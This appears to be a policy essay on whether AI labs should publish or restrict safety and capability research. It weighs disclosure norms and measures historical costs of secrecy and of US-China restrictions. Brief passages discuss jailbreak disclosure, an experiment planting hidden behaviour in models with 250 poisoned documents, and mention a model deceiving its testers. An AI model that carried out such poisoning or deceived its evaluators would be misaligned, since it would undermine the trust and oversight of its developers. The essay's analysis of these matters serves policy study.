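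Every evaluator with inside access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that holds a company's secrets arguably needs security as good as the company's, which a small nonprofit will struggle to afford.

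There is no common standard for such arrangements. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important tasks in AI security. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments, but the paper discloses this and the ranking came from the leaders they consulted.

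### When publishing helps defenders

The usual argument for publishing research on misuse comes from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. During the dispute over GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate the model, pointed out that the wait before publication often lasts only about a month. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that the comparison held for AI.

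Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and would not have found it otherwise. It most helps those skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the danger, enough of them will work on a solution, and a good solution exists and can spread easily. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

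Software flaws do well on this test because a patch often takes only weeks to write and reaches users automatically. Locks do badly. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often more like the lock case, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

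Their argument holds up fairly well for jailbreaks, but whether publishing one helps defenders depends on the model. A company can fix a jailbreak of a closed model on its own servers, and every user gets the fix at once. Within three weeks, Anthropic had blocked the technique that Amazon reported. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing after the fix therefore favours defenders, much as it does in software. A method that works on many companies' models is more dangerous to publish, because each company needs its own fix and the weakness may come from how all such models learn. Developers cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but publishing a jailbreak for such a model also adds little risk, since anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

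Published findings on data poisoning are harder to judge. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Attackers can learn from this result that poisoning takes little effort, while developers can learn that checking samples of their data will probably miss it. Because there are few frontier developers, a better filter could spread quickly among them. Publication therefore seems to favour defenders, provided somebody can build such a filter.

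Publishing alignment techniques, which make a model behave as its developers intend, helps other developers a good deal but gives most attackers little, because using the techniques requires the ability to train a model. Techniques for detecting misuse are riskier to publish because attackers can practise evading them. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a 2019 model that could both write and detect fake news. Articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector was trained on many of them.

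The framework supports publishing some parts of a capability test and withholding others. Defenders can learn from a worrying score about a danger they may have missed, while a skilled attacker gains little from it. The answers to a virology test help the people Shevlane and Dafoe worry about most, who could follow the answers but not work them out themselves. A developer can respond by filtering its own model, but it can't produce a vaccine.

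Their framework covers only deliberate misuse, and they say openness has other benefits that it does not count. The framework also leaves out wider effects of spreading the technology, so it can't settle whether a safety paper does harm by helping every developer build stronger models faster.

### Safety research that also improves models

The case for publishing safety research by default is that a safety technique protects people only from models whose developers use it. A company has good reason to want its competitors' models to be safe, and it loses little by sharing its techniques with them. Publication also exposes techniques that don't work, as the ten-example attack on unlearning showed. A company that had kept its unlearning method private might have gone on relying on it.

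The objection is that many safety results also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made language models far more useful as products. Tests can have the same effect, because an automatically marked capability test can serve as a training environment like the ones the K2 Team used. Publishing a realistic hacking test may therefore give every developer a way to train its next model to hack.

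The objection that publication helps competitors train stronger models is serious for some training methods and automated tests, but weak for much other safety research. An account of how a model deceived its testers, or evidence that a safeguard fails, does little to help a competitor train a stronger model. Companies that profit from secrecy raise this objection most readily, so they should have to explain what a competitor would gain from a particular result.

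Most of this work would remain open under the Corson criteria. Scores, baselines and reports of failed safeguards are not production techniques and have no direct military use. An alignment technique that also makes training more efficient could meet the first two criteria but would rarely meet the last, because several countries publish such work. Anthropic's redacted evidence comes closest to meeting all four, if it shows how to accelerate research in ways no other developer knows.

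The criteria work less well for biological test answers. The panel was concerned with what the Soviet military would gain, but the greater worry with these answers is a small group without expert virologists. A state with a weapons programme has virologists who could write the answers themselves, so an answer could be safe to share with a foreign government's scientists but too dangerous to put online.

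## What restriction costs and what it gains

Restricting research slows the people who would have built on it and can drive researchers out of a subject or a country, but it may also delay rivals in catching up. Economists have measured these harms in several episodes, from the First World War to the China Initiative, by comparing scientists or firms that a restriction strongly affected with similar ones that it largely spared. None of these studies covered frontier AI companies, so their numbers are only a rough guide.

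### The break-up of international science after 1914

When war broke out in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with those in Germany and the other Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived very late, and international conferences admitted only one side or did not take place. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the split with a boycott. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the effects using two worldwide censuses of university scientists and the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

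The share of citations to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from scientists' own country. Citations of prewar foreign work did not fall in this way. Scientists probably had not seen the new papers, since anyone who refused on principle to cite the enemy would have stopped citing the older papers too.

Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on the best domestic research, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The fall was at least twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3% or 5%, and output fell most among the most productive scientists.

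War disrupts science in many other ways, but the result held when the economists allowed for differences between camps and fields, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

A loss of 30% is probably near the upper limit for AI. American researchers today can read a Chinese preprint the day it appears, even if their funder forbids them to work with its authors. A closer parallel is the decision of leading companies to publish less, which cuts university researchers off from some of the best work in their field. The finding about the top 1% is worrying in that case, because so few companies train frontier models. But outsiders can still use the models and read the detailed recipes that developers such as DeepSeek publish, so they have much more access than an American biochemist had to work from Berlin in 1916.

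### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during the Second World War, covering about one in 25 patent applications, and lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses that date to measure the effects of secrecy. Because the orders ended together, an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for less than a year. Gross identified 8,475 of the affected applications, of which 6,353 eventually became patents, and compared them with other patents from the same field and year.

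Among firms without government research contracts, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than one filed in 1940. Citations from patents filed three or four years later accounted for most of the gap, which then faded. Gross concludes that the secrecy orders prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

Firms that received many orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and they had not resumed by 1960. Patent records cannot show whether a firm stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks the first is more likely, because small firms reacted most and would have found it harder than large firms to rely on trade secrets.

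Some inventions also failed to reach the market. Gross searched Du Pont's product catalogues for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Secrecy is less likely to cause commercial losses in AI than it was for wartime inventors. A company can keep its training recipe secret and still sell access to the model, whereas an inventor under a secrecy order often had nothing to sell. Secrecy is more likely to hold back follow-on work, since nobody can improve a method they have never heard of. That loss would also appear sooner than it did in wartime, because AI developers build on each other's results within months.

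Gross found no such loss for firms that held government research contracts. These firms could get permission to share secret inventions with other trusted firms, which may explain the difference. If so, AI companies that exchanged sensitive methods under an agreement might avoid part of the loss, but university groups outside the agreement would not.

### Collaboration with China since 2018

Three recent studies measure what happened to scientists in the United States and China after the US began investigating researchers with Chinese ties in 2018. All three compare scientists who had worked with colleagues in the other country to scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere.

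In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American life scientists, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares 35,140 lead researchers in the US life sciences who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to a control group of 78,086 who had published only with people in other foreign countries. After 2018 the researchers with collaborators in China published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers relative to the control group, and citations of those papers fell by 10.1%.

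The disclosed NIH investigations had involved only 214 scientists by July 2021, so the fall affected many more people than those under suspicion. In interviews, scientists told Jia and colleagues that they had lost funding, had lost students from China, and no longer wanted to start new joint projects.

The fall in citations may overstate the loss. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding from *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) that Chinese authors cited American authors less after 2018, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. An American paper could therefore lose citations without being any worse. The fall in the number of papers isn't affected by citation habits, but it is small.

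Biology laboratories also depend on the NIH more than AI laboratories depend on any one agency. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to AI because it covers all of science and engineering, including computing. It matches 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second. These exits were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and physics.

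Many scientists changed research topics. Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose prosecution was dropped, moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. Changing topics made up for some of the lost money in less sensitive fields, but not in the most sensitive ones, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware.

Research that loses its funding may still get done. An AI professor who loses a federal grant may find a company to pay for the work, or take a job at one. The country then keeps her skills, but she may no longer be free to publish.

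Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. Relative to the second group, the first group's citations fell by 6% after 2018, and the number of papers it published in the most-cited 5% of journals fell by about 9%. Researchers in the first group found new co-authors, but less accomplished ones.

By a rough calculation, Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in those top journals in 2021 and would otherwise have published about 72,000. Their total output of papers fell by only about 4%. Aghion and colleagues still call the overall effect relatively modest, because Chinese science kept growing quickly. They also note that another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect. Counts of papers in top journals are also a poor measure of research in AI, where much of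 the work is published at conferences.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss per affected researcher was about the same in China and the United States. More researchers were affected in China. In 2018, 146,000 researchers there had American co-authors, while 99,000 in the United States had Chinese co-authors. The restrictions therefore slowed both countries and may have slowed China slightly more.

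Co-authorship between the United States and China has not recovered. According to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, their technical collaboration peaked in 2019, although the United States is still China's largest research partner. In AI, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Britain and Germany are integrating with American research but not with Chinese research, so European partners have apparently not taken the Americans' place.

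### Fear and its effect on grant applications

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. This reluctance was more common among engineers and computer scientists than among scientists in other fields.

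The respondents were volunteers, and people with strong feelings about the China Initiative were probably the most likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that this bias exaggerates the effects. The government was also not the only cause of fear, since 65% of respondents said they felt unsafe because of anti-Asian hate and violence in the United States.

Of the 445 who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. Universities can count what they spend on compliance staff and training, but they have no record of the applications that computer scientists never write. For AI research, disclosure rules may do more harm by deterring these applications than by adding to compliance spending.

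### Who does AI research in the United States

Losing foreign researchers would hurt American AI more than it would hurt most other fields. The National Security Policy Center (2026) reports that international students earned nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded over the past decade.

There is no good count of AI researchers in the United States, so analysts often use NeurIPS authors as a sample of the best. The Economist traced the education of almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference. About 35% of those at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives a similar figure of 38% for 2022.

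NeurIPS data may overstate the Chinese share at the frontier, because leading American companies publish so little. The Economist also examined 483 people who had contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Individual teams can depend far more on immigrants. All 11 researchers whom Mark Zuckerberg named when he announced Meta's superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025). Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports that immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of 42 leading American AI start-ups.

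Visa records are less helpful. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found 1,043 AI workers in its fiscal year 2024 data on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. It identified most of them by job title, so it would have missed engineers at large companies who train models but have the official title "software engineer".

Most established AI researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 who were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to work in China.

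Those ten took a lot of knowledge with them. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Two others took leading roles at Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. Sheehan and Zhuang stress that people return home for many reasons, and Chinese companies now offer work at the frontier. Still, a policy that persuades even a few such people to leave gives away tacit knowledge that licensing cannot recover.

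The decline in new arrivals looks more worrying than the departures. The Economist reports that among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, the share who had remained there rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Among Chinese authors who had gone abroad for a graduate degree, the share who had returned rose from 12% to 28%. Better universities and jobs in China explain part of this, and American decisions probably explain some of the rest. In 2025, for example, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions.

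### What secrecy has gained

Gross also tested whether the wartime orders kept inventions out of public view. He searched the text of other patents and millions of scanned books for technical terms that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Until 1945 these terms were no more common than new terms from other patents. Once the office lifted the orders, use of the terms jumped in both patents and books and stayed high. Terms from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump.

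This is good evidence that the orders stopped public disclosure. It doesn't show that Germany or Japan lacked the inventions, since spying and independent invention wouldn't show up in books. The wartime graphite measurement remains the best example of a secret that hindered an enemy, but its effect depended on the enemy's mistake, so nobody could have predicted how much time it would gain.

Recent leads in AI have lasted months, about four for OpenAI's first reasoning model and three to seven for public closed models over open-weight ones. Secrecy accounts for only part of these leads, and computing power also contributes. Even if OpenAI had published everything, a rival would still have needed time to find the chips and train a model.

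Rivals also adapt to restrictions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American chip controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and how Chinese developers responded with models that need less computing power. Secrecy about methods could similarly give rivals a reason to build up their own research teams. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China.

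The gains from restriction are harder to measure than the costs. Databases record papers, citations and grants for millions of scientists, so economists can see when one group falls behind another. Measuring a gain requires knowing when a rival would have learned a method if nobody had kept it secret. The rival won't disclose this, and the company that owns the secret may not know. Secrets that nobody has rediscovered are also left out of the count.

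The benefit may also have little to do with scientific output. If a few months' delay lets software makers repair a serious flaw before criminals can exploit it, the attacks it prevented do not appear in the data. The lack of measured gains is therefore weak evidence of whether the gains are small or large, although officials who want a restriction have sometimes treated it as good evidence that they are large.

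### An illustrative sum

As a simple illustration, suppose secrecy delays a rival by *d* months but slows the developer's own work by a share *s* for *T* months. The developer gains *d* months of lead and loses *sT*, for a net change of *d* − *sT* months.

Suppose a secrecy policy lasts 36 months and delays rivals by six months. If it slows the developer by 10%, the developer loses 3.6 months of progress and its lead grows by 2.4 months. If it slows the developer by 20%, the loss is 7.2 months and the lead shrinks by 1.2 months. The table also includes a four-month delay, roughly the head start OpenAI had with its reasoning model.

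| Slowdown in own work | Progress lost over 36 months | Net change if the rival's delay is 6 months | Net change if the rival's delay is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 months | +4.2 months | +2.2 months |
| 10% | 3.6 months | +2.4 months | +0.4 months |
| 16.7% | 6.0 months | 0 | −2.0 months |
| 20% | 7.2 months | −1.2 months | −3.2 months |
| 30% | 10.8 months | −4.8 months | −6.8 months |

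Secrecy breaks even when the fraction by which it slows research, *s*, equals the delay it gains, *d*, divided by the length of the policy, *T*. The delay is gained only once, while the slowdown adds up for as long as the policy lasts. A 10% slowdown cancels a six-month gain after five years. A company that needs secrecy for a few months before a release therefore has a better case than a government that wants to close off a field indefinitely.

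The sum assumes that the rival moves at its own pace after the initial delay. If the restriction also slows the rival by a share *r*, the net change becomes *d* − (*s* − *r*)*T*. The study by Aghion and colleagues helps estimate *r*. It found that researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors lost 6% of their output. If every AI researcher in China lost that much, China would fall about 2.2 months further behind over three years. The true figure would be lower, because not all of them had relied heavily on American co-authors. A rival that mostly copies would also slow down whenever the developer did, since it would have less to copy. The developer could then keep its lead while both made less progress.

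The studies by Gross, Iaria and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and Li and colleagues are relevant to *s*, but none of them measures it for AI. The 30% that Iaria and colleagues found would turn either delay in the table into a clear loss, but it describes scientists who suddenly lost the foreign research they relied on most. The 2% to 10% from Jia and colleagues applies only to people who had worked with China. If 35% of a country's AI researchers were exposed in that way and each lost 10% of their output, the whole field would slow by 3.5% and lose about 1.3 months over three years. The 17.5% from Li and colleagues is a loss of funding, which made the work harder, but it doesn't measure how much less work was done. Xie and colleagues measured fears and intentions, which help explain the slowdown but don't quantify it.

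A developer's own security measures can also slow its work, though nobody has measured by how much. Sealed teams and offline workstations, which the highest security levels call for, would probably slow work more than a rule about talent programmes. Interruptions, such as the nearly three weeks in June 2026 when researchers lost access to two Anthropic models, also delay research.

The value of *d* depends heavily on what a restriction covers. Most of the measured harm to research since 2018 comes from investigations and funding rules aimed at scientists who publish their results. A rival can read those results anyway, so *d* is probably small, and even a 3.5% slowdown could cause a net loss within a year or so. A company that guards an unpublished training pipeline might delay a rival by several months, while slowing its own work little more than it already does for commercial reasons.
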